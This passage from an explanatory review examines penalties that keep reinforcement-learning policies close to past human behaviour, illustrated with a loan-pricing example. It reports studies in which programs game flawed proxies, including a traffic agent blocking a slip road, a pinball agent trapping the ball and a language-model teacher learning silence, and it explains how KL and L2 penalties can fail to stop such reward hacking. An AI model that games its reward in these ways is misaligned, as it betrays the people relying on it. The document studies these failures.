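| 0.1 | 0.95 | 4.50 |

Weakening the penalty for departing from past behaviour led to much more trading and slightly worse results. Imitation alone had a Calmar ratio of 0.96, so optimising for the reward brought no improvement in the run with the weakest penalty. A fourth run, with the strongest penalty and faster training, reached 1.74, a larger difference than any produced by changing the balance between reward and penalty. The main method reached 4.04.

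The results also depended on the teacher. Reinforcement learning improved on imitation with all four teachers, and the best imitation policy led to the best final one. But one teacher whose imitator lost money led to a final Calmar ratio of 1.86, higher than the 1.07 from another whose imitator made money. A starting strategy can therefore be useful without being profitable, perhaps because it introduces the program to sensible combinations of positions.

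Li and Chen (2025), in *FinFlowRL*, use imitation more restrictively. Their system is a market maker, which continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They simulated many market conditions, found the best of several existing strategies for each, and trained a model to copy that strategy's decisions. They then froze the model and used reinforcement learning to control only the random noise that the model turns into prices. The policy can therefore choose only prices that the imitation model can generate, and there is no penalty weight to adjust.

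The next table shows average profit in simulated markets. The traditional strategy is the more profitable of the two standard formulas they tested.

| Market | Traditional strategy | Imitation alone | Imitation, then learning | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile, many orders | 25.10 | 23.91 | 26.33 | 14.76 |
| Volatile, few orders | 13.56 | 12.97 | 14.32 | 9.29 |
| Calm, many orders | 25.87 | 23.82 | 26.27 | 26.74 |
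| Calm, few orders | 13.91 | 12.93 | 14.29 | 19.80 |

In every market, adding learning to imitation raised profit by about 10%. Imitation alone again earned less than an existing strategy, so between 44% and 84% of that gain, depending on the market, only made up the shortfall. The program that learned without imitation did badly in volatile markets. In the calm market with few orders, it earned 39% more than the combined system, but its drawdown was almost five times as large.

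Li and Chen discuss the difficulties of testing the system on real market data but report no results from such a test. Some profit figures in their text differ from those in their results table. The numbers here come from the table.

### A target made with hindsight

In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Goluža, Kovačević and colleagues (2024) put "imitation feedback" directly into the reward of a program that decides each minute whether to hold gold, crude oil or an S&P 500 contract. The "expert" it imitates is an algorithm that searches the whole price history, including later prices, for the trades that would have made the most money after commission. The imitation target is therefore set with hindsight and does not record how a person or an earlier strategy traded.

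The reward is the program's profit minus the expert's. Suppose the price is about to rise by $3 and the expert holds the asset. Ignoring commission, the program's reward is $3 − $3 = $0 if it also holds the asset and $0 − $3 = −$3 if it stays out. An ordinary profit reward would be $3 for holding and $0 for staying out, so holding is better by $3 under either reward.

The program's trades are too small to affect prices, so they can't change the expert's profit. Subtracting that profit therefore lowers the reward for every action by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas an L2 penalty usually changes which action is best. Goluža and colleagues compare the subtraction to a *baseline*, a standard way of making rewards less noisy during training.

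The change helped in their backtest, which ran from October 2022 to March 2024. The program's annual return rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on gold and from 8.8% to 11.0% on the S&P 500, and its annual loss on oil shrank from 12.8% to 6.5%. However, drawdowns grew on the S&P 500 and oil. The new reward also had an extra setting, the commission assumed for the expert, which they tuned on earlier data. The study is evidence that a less noisy reward can help a trading program learn, but it does not show what happens when a program must give up profit to stay near past decisions.

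Goluža and colleagues also trained a program on imitation feedback alone. They describe its results as highly unsatisfactory and leave them out of their tables. Poor results are unsurprising, because the expert's decisions depend on later prices and the program has only current indicators.

### Penalising disagreement instead of distance

A designer who distrusts profit estimates can penalise uncertainty directly. One way is to train several models on the same records and measure how much their predictions differ. In its simplest form, the objective is then

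average predicted profit − c × disagreement

where c sets the strength of the caution. Suppose that a lender's models predict an average profit of $630 at a rate of 9% and $650 at 16%, with standard deviations across the models of $5 and $60. With c at 1, the scores are $625 and $590, so the lender charges 9%. The old rate does not enter the calculation. If the lender used to charge 7%, the move to 9% incurs no penalty for being new.

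*AlphaManager* (Campello, Cong and Zhou, 2023) applies this idea to the decisions of company managers, using records of nearly 20,000 US-listed firms from 1976 to 2023. One part of the system predicts a firm's next quarter from its current condition and its managers' decisions. Another part uses reinforcement learning to find decisions that would raise a chosen objective, such as market value, according to those predictions. The predictions come from several neural networks with the same design but different random starting points. Where their outputs differ, the system treats the prediction as unreliable and becomes more cautious.

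When the goal was short-term growth in market value, the recommended decisions outperformed the managers' actual decisions by 10.1% a quarter. That advantage would compound to about 47% if it recurred every quarter for a year. But no firm followed the recommendations, so the gain depends on predictions of what would have happened.

Those predictions are weak for market value. Their *R²*, the share of variation across firms that they account for, was 3.2% on data the networks had not seen, compared with 64.7% for growth in book assets. Much of the movement in share prices is unpredictable, so a low R² does not by itself mean that the estimated effects of decisions are wrong, but it does make a gain of 10.1% look large. If the predictions are unbiased, an R² of 3.2% means that they vary only about 18% as much as actual growth. If market value growth had a hypothetical standard deviation of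 25 points a quarter, the predictions would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and a gain of 10.1 points would be more than twice that. In that case, either the recommended decisions are much better than most in the records, or the search has found errors in the model.

It is also hard to tell whether managers' decisions cause changes in market value. Without data on those decisions for the coming quarter, R² for market value was negative, so the predictions were worse than using an average. The decisions therefore carry most of the predictive information, but they may reflect news that managers already had. A manager who has just won a large contract may expand the factory, and the share price may rise because of the contract. A model without data on the contract could attribute the rise to the expansion and recommend expansion to every company.

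The networks can all make the same mistake about this, because they learn from the same records. Campello and colleagues intend their measure of disagreement to guard against such problems. It can detect predictions far from the data, but it is much less likely to detect a false pattern that runs throughout the data. A penalty on distance from past decisions would at least limit how far the system acted on that pattern, though it would also limit its response to true ones.

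Disagreement between the models is a more direct measure if the designer is worried about limited evidence, and methods that use it have also done well on simulated robots. It cannot replace an imitation penalty if the aim is to win over staff or reproduce the behaviour of real firms, because it allows any change on which the models agree.

### The missing comparisons

In both trading studies that report results for imitation alone, the program trained by imitation earned less than an existing strategy, and learning from profit then improved it. Whether a program could do without imitation depended on how hard profit was to estimate. Learning from profit alone failed in cryptocurrency trading and did badly in volatile simulated markets, but it earned the most in calm ones. Similarly, the price optimiser beat CQL when its model of demand was right or nearly right, and lost narrowly otherwise.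 This pattern fits the formula, in which the best share of imitation rises with the error in the estimates.

The studies cannot show how much imitation is best. The table lists two comparisons that would help to answer that question.

| Study | Did it vary the pull towards history? | Did it test imitation alone? | Source of profit figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khraishi and Okhrati | Yes, for CQL's weight | No, only the old prices | Estimated and simulated demand |
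| Bian and colleagues | No | No | Simulated demand |
| Goluža and colleagues | No | Yes, but without figures | Backtest |
| Li and Chen | No | Yes | Simulated market |
| Wang and colleagues | Only in a side experiment | Yes | Backtest |

The most important missing experiment is a *sweep* of λ, which would train the same system with many penalty weights, from zero to nearly pure imitation, and measure profit at each. The tests of CQL's weight and of the absolute-distance penalty in cryptocurrency trading come closest, but neither uses an L2 penalty for departing from recorded human decisions.

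The pricing studies also lack a cloned policy. The lender's old prices are not a substitute for one, because a clone loses any judgement that staff did not record. If a penalised policy earned 10% more than the old prices and a clone earned 8% more, most of the improvement would come from replacing inconsistent decisions with their average rather than from pursuing profit. Without the clone, researchers would credit the whole 10% to the profit term.

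The simulated loan customers of Khraishi and Okhrati would suit both comparisons, because the true profit at every rate is known. A test on real customers would be harder, but lenders have used cautious pricing systems before. Khraishi and Okhrati describe a 2003 system that Bank One, a US bank, adopted for its credit cards. It could lower interest rates or raise credit limits, but not the reverse. Its designers estimated that it increased annual profit by about 5%, or $75 million.

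## Does closeness to history guard against a badly specified objective?

The penalty can protect the lender from errors in estimating profit, but an objective can also leave out something people care about. The lender's profit figure includes its own loss when a borrower defaults, but not the borrower's. Even with perfect profit estimates, a program could choose rates that harm borrowers more than they benefit the lender.

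More records reduce estimation error but don't supply what the objective omits. Suppose the old rate is 10% and the most profitable rate is 14%, but the best rate would be 12% if borrowers' losses counted. An imitation share of 0.5 gives 12%, and it remains the best share however many loans the lender records. Lowering λ as the records accumulate would move the lender away from the best rate. If counting borrowers' losses instead made the best rate 9%, the lender would do better to copy its old rate than to move towards 14%. Imitation therefore helps only to the extent that past rates reflected what the objective omits.

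### A limit on distance

As before, the program chooses an action a over the historical action h only if the extra estimated profit covers the penalty:

profit(a) − profit(h) ≥ λ‖a − h‖²

Dividing by λ gives a limit on distance:

‖a − h‖² ≤ (profit(a) − profit(h)) / λ

Suppose no rate could raise estimated profit by more than $100 and λ is 4. The squared distance is then at most 25, so the new rate stays within 5 points of the old one. Raising λ to 16 halves this limit to 2.5 points. These limits hold for a profit curve of any shape, as long as training finds an action at least as good as h. If the curve bends downwards everywhere, as a downward-opening parabola does, the squared distance is at most 12.5 when λ is 4, so the new rate stays within about 3.5 points of the old one.

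The limit depends on the *estimated* gain. If an error in the profit model makes a distant rate look $10,000 better than the old one, the program may move by up to 50 points.

The inequality also has no term for harm. To turn a limit on distance into a limit on harm, the lender needs to know how quickly harm grows with distance. Suppose each point of change costs borrowers at most $20. A move of D points then costs them at most $20D, and with λ at 4 the program makes it only if it earns the lender at least $4D² more. The worst case is a move of 2.5 points, which earns the lender $25 and costs borrowers $50, a net loss of $25. In general, if harm is at most c dollars per point, the net loss is at most c²/(4λ) dollars, so doubling λ halves this limit.

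This guarantee requires accurate profit estimates and counts a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar for borrowers. It also requires harm to grow gradually, but harm jumps when a small rate rise crosses a legal limit.

### Choices that do not affect the measured reward

Imitation protects best where the choice doesn't affect the measured reward. If two repayment schedules earn the lender the same profit, even a tiny L2 penalty keeps the old one. Staff may have chosen it because borrowers found it easier to manage, and the program then preserves that benefit without anyone adding it to the objective.

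KL penalties have a similar effect on language models. Developers often train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a *reward model* fitted to people's judgements scores each reply. A KL penalty discourages departures from the original model. Two replies with equal scores keep their original relative odds, according to the reweighting formula in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. If the original model gave a polite reply nine times as often as an equally scored rude one, the trained model still gives the polite reply nine times as often.

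Staying close to past behaviour gives less protection once the score favours the worse reply. If a polite reply was originally about nine times as common as a rude one, and the KL weight is β, a score advantage of 5β multiplies the rude reply's relative odds by about 148, making it about 16 times as common as the polite one. With an L2 penalty, the program also gives up some of an unmeasured benefit if that earns enough profit.

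### Choosing among past decisions

A *quantilizer* ranks the actions people might take by estimated value and picks one at random from the top, say, 10%, with each action's chance proportional to how often people take it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising, which picks the action with the highest estimated value.

Under this rule, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in past practice, so the average harm is at most ten times what it was. This limit holds even if nobody specifies what the harm is. Suppose one past quote in 1,000 led to a $20,000 loss for a borrower, an average of $20 per quote. The quantilizer's average is then at most $200, which it reaches if every harmful quote is among the most profitable tenth. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the corresponding factor as 100 for a choice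 from the top 1%.

An L2 penalty does not guarantee protection against a badly specified objective. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits performance into an explicit reward and an implicit part that the designer left out. If the implicit part can only lower performance, and lowers it by k on average in past practice, a quantilizer that uses the top share q loses at most k/q to it. But with continuous actions, a method that picks one action by maximising a weighted sum of reward and imitation, as the L2 penalty does, can do arbitrarily badly. For example, if rates can take any value, staff have essentially no chance of quoting exactly 11%, so a disaster that occurs only at 11% would not show up in their record, and the method could still choose that rate.

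This worst case is extreme. If harm grows by at most a known amount per point, the bound of c²/(4λ) applies to the L2 penalty. Carey's result is most relevant to harms that appear suddenly, such as breaking a law or triggering a contract clause.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the distribution of past actions and behave poorly in repeated games. If two decisions each become ten times as likely, their combination can become a hundred times as likely. This matters when harm depends on a combination of decisions, such as every lender in a town raising its rates at once.

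Carey tested quantilizers on three modified games. In each, a program that learned only from the explicit reward exploited it. A simulated robot that earned reward for leaning forward fell over instead of hopping, and a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than these programs in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in the robot game but did somewhat worse than it in the other two, including pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from copying people rather than from selecting their best actions.

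### Small changes that add up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study objectives that worked well enough under past practice but fail when a program optimises them. They define a *proxy* as a reward that correlates with the true one across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces, and *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy in a way that gives a lower true reward than the reference policy did. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a program that maximises average speed stops a car on the slip road so that nobody can merge and slow the motorway traffic, leaving the cars behind it waiting indefinitely.

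Their main theorem limits the damage. Measuring gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, and writing r for the correlation,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of how much more often the new policy produces particular situations and actions than the reference policy did. If the new policy produces half of the old cases twice as often and the rest never, χ² is 1. With χ² at 1 and r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but with a proxy gain of 0.5 the true reward could fall by up to 0.125.

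The divergence covers the situations a policy leads to as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin, so the program gives slightly less insulin. Its doses stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The table shows true rewards in four simulations, where higher is better. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

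| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Omits political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | Gives priority to insulin costs | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
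| Watering tomatoes | Counts plants that only appear watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Either penalty prevented a collapse, but the penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. These are median results at the best weight for each method, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer usually cannot measure. In the traffic simulation, raising the weight on the action penalty from 0.00004 to 0.0001 improved the true reward from −50.84 to −1.29.

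Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a large family of penalties on actions, including KL divergence, cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. Squared distance is outside this family, but it also does not penalise drift in the lender's situation, which can be profitable. Suppose λ is 9 and the lender charges 0.1 points more than it used to, so the penalty is 9 cents per application. Suppose also that each quarter at the higher rate leaves more borrowers in long-term debt, which permanently adds 2 cents of profit and 4 cents of harm per application. After ten quarters, the program earns an extra 20 cents per application and borrowers lose 40 cents, but the penalty is still 9 cents. With a larger λ, the higher rate takes longer to pay off, but it still can.

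For a one-off loan, the lender's rate has no effect on which applicants arrive, so penalising situations adds nothing, and the theorem can also be applied to squared distance. If old and new rates follow normal distributions with the same spread and means g standard deviations apart, χ² equals exp(g²) − 1. With r at 0.8, the deduction inside the brackets is 0.79 when g is 1, 4.4 when g is 2 and 54 when g is 3. A squared penalty grows only in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9, so one that is just strong enough for small departures is much too weak for large ones. If the new policy always quotes one exact rate, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

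RLHF usually treats each reply as a one-off decision too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in this setting, using a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. In a separate comparison with the original model's replies, the median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. But one of the five KL runs failed badly, with a win rate of only 12%, whereas every chi-squared run had a win rate of at least 52%.

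### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true value plus an error. In this model, whether a KL penalty stops a program from pursuing the error depends on how common extreme errors are. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the chance of an error above t dollars is 1/t³. Errors above $1,000 then occur once in a billion actions. A policy that raises this chance to 1% adds at least $10 to the average measured reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of errors above $1 million from one in a billion billion to one in 100,000 also adds at least $10, but at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an action was, while the size of the error grows much faster. With heavy-tailed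 errors, a policy can therefore gain any amount of measured reward without truly improving, while staying as close to the original policy as the designer likes.

By contrast, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if the errors and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two language reward models looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would score unusually well. If 1% of replies used the best text they found, the average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring, though their search was not exhaustive and they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. Their theorem shows only that disastrous policies exist, and training may not find them.

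The result matters for investment because, as they point out, financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping a trading program's reward would remove extreme errors, but it would also penalise a large loss and a ruinous one equally.

Their proof does not cover a squared-distance (L2) penalty, under which an error's distance from past practice matters more than its rarity. If the old rate was 10%, λ is 4, and a software fault makes a rate of 10.1% appear to earn an extra $1,000, the L2 penalty for exploiting the fault is only 4 cents. A KL penalty would rule out 10.1% if nobody had ever charged it. The L2 penalty makes errors further from the old rate harder to exploit, but if rates must lie between 5% and 15%, it cannot exceed $100, and an error worth more than that can outweigh it anywhere in the range. Without limits on the rate, errors can keep drawing the program further away only if they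 grow faster than the square of the distance.

### When the record of the past is a guess

A penalty often compares the policy with a model of past behaviour rather than with the behaviour itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty can fail because of this difference. In situations it has never seen, a model that accounts for its uncertainty gives some probability to actions people would never take. A policy trained to maximise reward can then select those actions despite the penalty.

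They prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of past behaviour. After an unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small. The bound on this divergence depends mainly on how simple the objective and the event are to describe, and it does not fall as the training data grow. Nobody can build this imitator, so they also tested a real language model, Mixtral.

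In one experiment, a program played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The experiment limited the program's total KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. The program learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was safer than risking a negative reply. Switching to silence used up much of the allowed divergence at the start, but staying silent added little.

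With an allowance of 10, the program could make a behaviour routine even if the original model produced it only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers are silent even that often in real conversations, so the program was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher above this program in 85% of cases, and in 89% when the allowance was 20. These figures come from only a few training runs and exclude one in which the program had not learned to earn much reward.

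They had first tried a fixed KL penalty, the usual method. Once the program found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the program from learning at all.

Part of this argument does not apply to squared distance. KL divergence can be small between the policy and the imitator, and between the people and the imitator, yet infinite between the policy and the people. With ordinary distance, the gap between the policy and the people is at most the sum of the other two gaps. If the estimated old rate is within half a point of what staff would charge, and the new rate is within one point of that estimate, the new rate is within 1.5 points of what staff would charge.

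The problem of unfamiliar situations remains, because h is then only an extrapolation and may be wrong by any amount.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when plausible models of past behaviour disagree. In theory, a KL limit relative to this imitator is, with high probability, at least as strict as one relative to the people it imitates, but nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator. A lender could do something similar by fitting several models of h and referring an application to an underwriter when their predictions differ widely. Like checking for disagreement between profit models, this would miss any mistake that all the models share.

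### When past practice was at fault

All these safeguards assume that past behaviour was acceptable. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning: a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. This condition can fail in lending. If staff routinely overcharged one group of customers, and the profit objective doesn't penalise unfairness, both the objective and the past behaviour are flawed.

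Suppose two groups repay equally well and respond to prices in the same way, but staff charged one 10% and the other 12%. The most profitable rate for both is 11%. With k at 2 and λ at 3, the imitation share is 0.75, so the program charges 10.25% and 11.75%, which preserves three quarters of the unjustified gap. Compared with the staff's rates, charging both groups 11% would add $1 of profit per application in each group but incur a penalty of $3. The penalty depends only on the distance from the staff's rate, so lowering the second group's rate to 11% is penalised as much as raising it to 13%.

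A quantilizer can make such a fault worse. If 1% of past quotes were discriminatory and also the most profitable, they could make up 10% of the quotes it selects. A policy that merely preserved the discrimination would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because it would be no worse than past practice.

The lender can correct h before training. If it sets h to 10% for both groups, the program charges both 10.25%, and the penalty helps keep the rates equal. But the lender has to know which past differences were unjustified. It could instead penalise only increases, much as Bank One's credit-card system could lower interest rates but not raise them. The second group's rate would then fall to 11%, while the first group's would still rise to only 10.25%. But nothing would restrain the program if an error made a very low rate look profitable.

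Removing the penalty would not always remove the discrimination either. If the second group had paid more because its members found it harder to compare lenders, the most profitable rate for them could be 13%. Charging them more would then both increase profit and match past behaviour, so no value of λ would close the gap.

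## How can a policy copy history while appearing to optimise?

A program that only copied a lender's old rates could still achieve a rising reward during training, get a favourable result when the lender tests it on old loans, and give the lender a profitable first year.

### Rising reward and good years

Suppose again that the old rate is 10%, the most profitable rate is 14%, k is 2 and λ is 9. An untrained network's rates are more or less arbitrary, so suppose it starts at 18%. Training lowers the rate to 10.4%, which has the highest penalised reward.

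| Rate | Extra profit over 10% | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, at the start | $0 | $576 | −$576 |
| 10.4%, after training | $3.04 | $1.44 | $1.60 |
| 10%, a pure copy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The total reward rises by $577.60 per application. Of this, $574.56 comes from the smaller penalty and only $3.04 from profit. A program that learned nothing except the old rate would have gained $576, so a graph of total reward would look almost the same for both programs. The size of the rise depends mainly on where training started. If it had started at 10%, the total would have risen by $1.60.

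A policy that copies past decisions earns whatever those decisions would earn now. Suppose profit per application rose from $600 last year to $660 in the program's first year. If capital became cheaper and the old rates would have earned $655 in that first year, the program added only $5. In the cryptocurrency backtest of Wang and colleagues, even the policy trained only to imitate made money, because the strategy it copied did well over that period. Conversely, a much-improved policy may still lose money in a recession. The lender therefore needs to know what the old rates would have earned in the same period, which it can find out by continuing to charge them to a random share of applicants.

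### Testing a policy on old records

Without a live trial, the lender has to estimate from old loans what the new policy would have earned. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe the problems with doing this for medical treatment. Many of the standard methods use *importance sampling*, which gives each record a weight:

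weight = (chance that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (chance that the old policy took it)

Suppose staff quoted one kind of applicant 7% half the time and 9% the other half, and the new policy would quote 9% in 80% of cases. Each loan at 9% then has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each loan at 7% has a weight of 0.4. The weighted average profit estimates what the new policy would have earned. When a customer's record contains several decisions, the method multiplies their weights.

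Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few records then determine most of the result. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 1,000 loans, half at each rate, the effective sample size is about 735. If each of 1,000 customers had ten such decisions, it would be only about 46. Under a policy identical to the staff's, every record has a weight of 1 and the effective sample size is the full 1,000, so the test is most precise for policies that copy the staff.

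This can bias the choice between policies. Suppose a near-copy would add $3 per application and a bolder policy would add $12, but their estimated gains have standard errors of $1 and $8 respectively. A lender that adopts a policy only if its estimated gain exceeds two standard errors would approve the near-copy 84% of the time and the bolder policy 31% of the time. That caution may be sensible, but the near-copy's higher approval rate does not mean that it earns more.

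Gottesman and colleagues show how severe the problem can be. They used hospital records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, keeping 3,855 patients for testing. Every four hours, a policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. On average, only 25 test patients had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended, so only those patients counted in its evaluation. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for the patient's condition matched just 167 patients. An L2-penalised policy also chooses a single action in each state, so a long sequence of its decisions would rarely match the records exactly either.

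The matching patients who counted towards the learned policy's score also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that policy's score, and they were less ill to begin with.

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to examine the weights, to consider only actions that doctors took often enough to evaluate, and to prefer policies similar to the doctors' own. This is sound advice for getting a reliable estimate, but it also restricts the search to policies that are hard to tell apart from copies. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another common response, "softening" the policy so that it sometimes chooses actions other than the one it ranks highest. More records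 then count towards the estimate, but the estimate applies to the softened policy instead of the one the lender would use.

Some researchers avoid weights and plot patients' outcomes against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. If deaths are rarest where the gap is zero, the recommendations seem good. Gottesman and colleagues obtained the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The sickest patients received the largest doses and were most likely to die, so large gaps coincided with deaths whatever the policy recommended. A lender could make the same mistake. If staff charged risky borrowers more, a policy that recommended the lowest rate for everybody would look good because its largest gaps would be on loans that defaulted.

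Another approach is to fit a separate value function to the records and use it only to evaluate the finished policy. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, did this for drug treatment after a stroke, using records of 44,894 Korean patients. Importance sampling was impractical because its effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. The learning programs' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as the separate evaluation's, so a program's own estimate is poor evidence that its policy works.

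Even the separate evaluation could mislead. With one version of the reward, it estimated that the learned policy outperformed doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This gain was statistically significant but small, since one grade on the seven-grade disability scale is worth 0.167. Rhee then adjusted each patient's outcome by subtracting the outcome predicted from their condition before treatment. The estimated advantage fell to 0.0025, which is indistinguishable from zero.

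Treatment cannot change how ill a patient was on arrival. In an exact evaluation, the subtraction would therefore shift the doctors' and the program's scores by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The fall suggests that the evaluation had counted differences between patients as an effect of treatment. However, the adjusted reward also leaves out separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which may explain part of the fall. A lender can run a similar check by predicting each loan's profit from the applicant's details, without the rate, and subtracting that prediction from the actual profit. If the new policy's estimated advantage mostly disappears, the lender should not trust the estimate.

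### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

A policy can also perform well, and even beat a clone, without learning anything from the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods. They trained some on the true rewards and others on rewards that were all zero, random, or reversed in sign, which rewarded the policy for doing badly. They then scored every policy by the true reward.

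The table gives results for ATAC, a *pessimistic* method, meaning it assumes the worst about actions and situations missing from the records.

| Robot records | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
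| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper records, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true one. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the data were collected. Recording stopped when the robot fell, so longer runs usually had higher scores. A pessimistic program avoids situations where the records stop, which means keeping Hopper upright, so it learns to hop well whatever the reward is. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct" and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method will find a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward if every policy that stays within the records performs well under the true one.

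The other rows show the limits of this effect. The medium-replay records come from many versions of a policy, so they contain good and bad ways of staying upright, and the program can't tell them apart without the true reward. HalfCheetah's runs all have the same length, so in its medium-expert records only the reward separates expert from mediocre behaviour, and policies trained on wrong rewards did worse than the clone. In the expert records, staying close to the data is enough to perform well.

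One of the five methods, the *decision transformer*, predicts the next action from a run's recent history and a target for total reward. On the medium-expert HalfCheetah records, it scored 78.8 with the true reward and between 78.3 and 81.1 with the wrong rewards, well above the clone's 67.9 in every case. Without the wrong-reward scores, its lead over the clone would probably look like evidence that it had learned from the reward.

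The true reward did have some influence on the experiment, because Li and colleagues used the policies' true scores to choose the degree of pessimism for the other four methods, separately for each dataset and type of reward. A lender with only old loans could not do this. Also, none of the five methods uses an L2 penalty. With profit set to zero everywhere, the best policy under an L2 penalty is to charge the historical rate h, so it should match a clone but not beat it.

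When past practice is good, a strong L2 penalty can still hide a faulty objective. If the sign of profit is reversed in the lender example, the program is trained to lose money, but with λ at 9 it still charges 9.5%, compared with 10.4% for the correct program. If the old rate earns $600 per application, the correct program earns about $603 and the reversed one about $596, a difference of just over 1%.

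The records can make copying look good, as the Hopper data did. If a lender's file omits branches that closed after heavy losses, a program that copies the remaining branches will avoid some of the closed branches' mistakes. The choice of records causes this, so it would happen even if the program ignored profit.

### Repeating the last action

A policy can also copy in a simpler way, by repeating its own last action. This often happens because an input reveals that action.

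de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a program that learns to drive from video of a human driver. If the video includes the dashboard, the program can see a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. It may then learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps out. Its predictions on recorded drives are excellent, because the light and the braking always go together. On the road, the light comes on only after the program has braked, so the program may never start braking.

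Extra information can improve a policy's fit to the records while making the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game, which trained the same kind of network with and without information about the car's recent path. The network given the recent path predicted held-out decisions better but drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

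Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the "copycat problem" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A driver waiting at a red light brakes until it turns green, then accelerates. A program that always predicts the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. But if the program drives the car itself, it repeats its own braking and never leaves the light.

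To detect such copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. They tested expert policies and clones that saw the two most recent observations. For the Hopper robot, the prediction error was about 8 times smaller for the clone than for the expert, and for a humanoid robot it was about 38 times smaller. The clones were much more repetitive than the experts they copied. Across the six simulated robots, clones whose actions were easier to predict tended to earn less reward relative to the expert. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

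Loan rates change slowly, so a lender could easily have the same problem. Suppose staff changed a rate twice in 24 months, by one point each time. A program that repeats last month's recorded rate matches the staff's rate in 22 of those months. With λ at 9, its average penalty is 75 cents. Once the program sets the rates, it repeats its own rate from last month and may never change it. A profit term should counteract this, but neither study of repeated actions included one, so how well it works is unknown.

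The problem can also affect the reference point, h. If the designer estimates h with a model that takes last month's rate as an input, the model may learn to return that rate. After launch, h then stays close to the program's own previous rate and moves with it, although the designer believes h is fixed.

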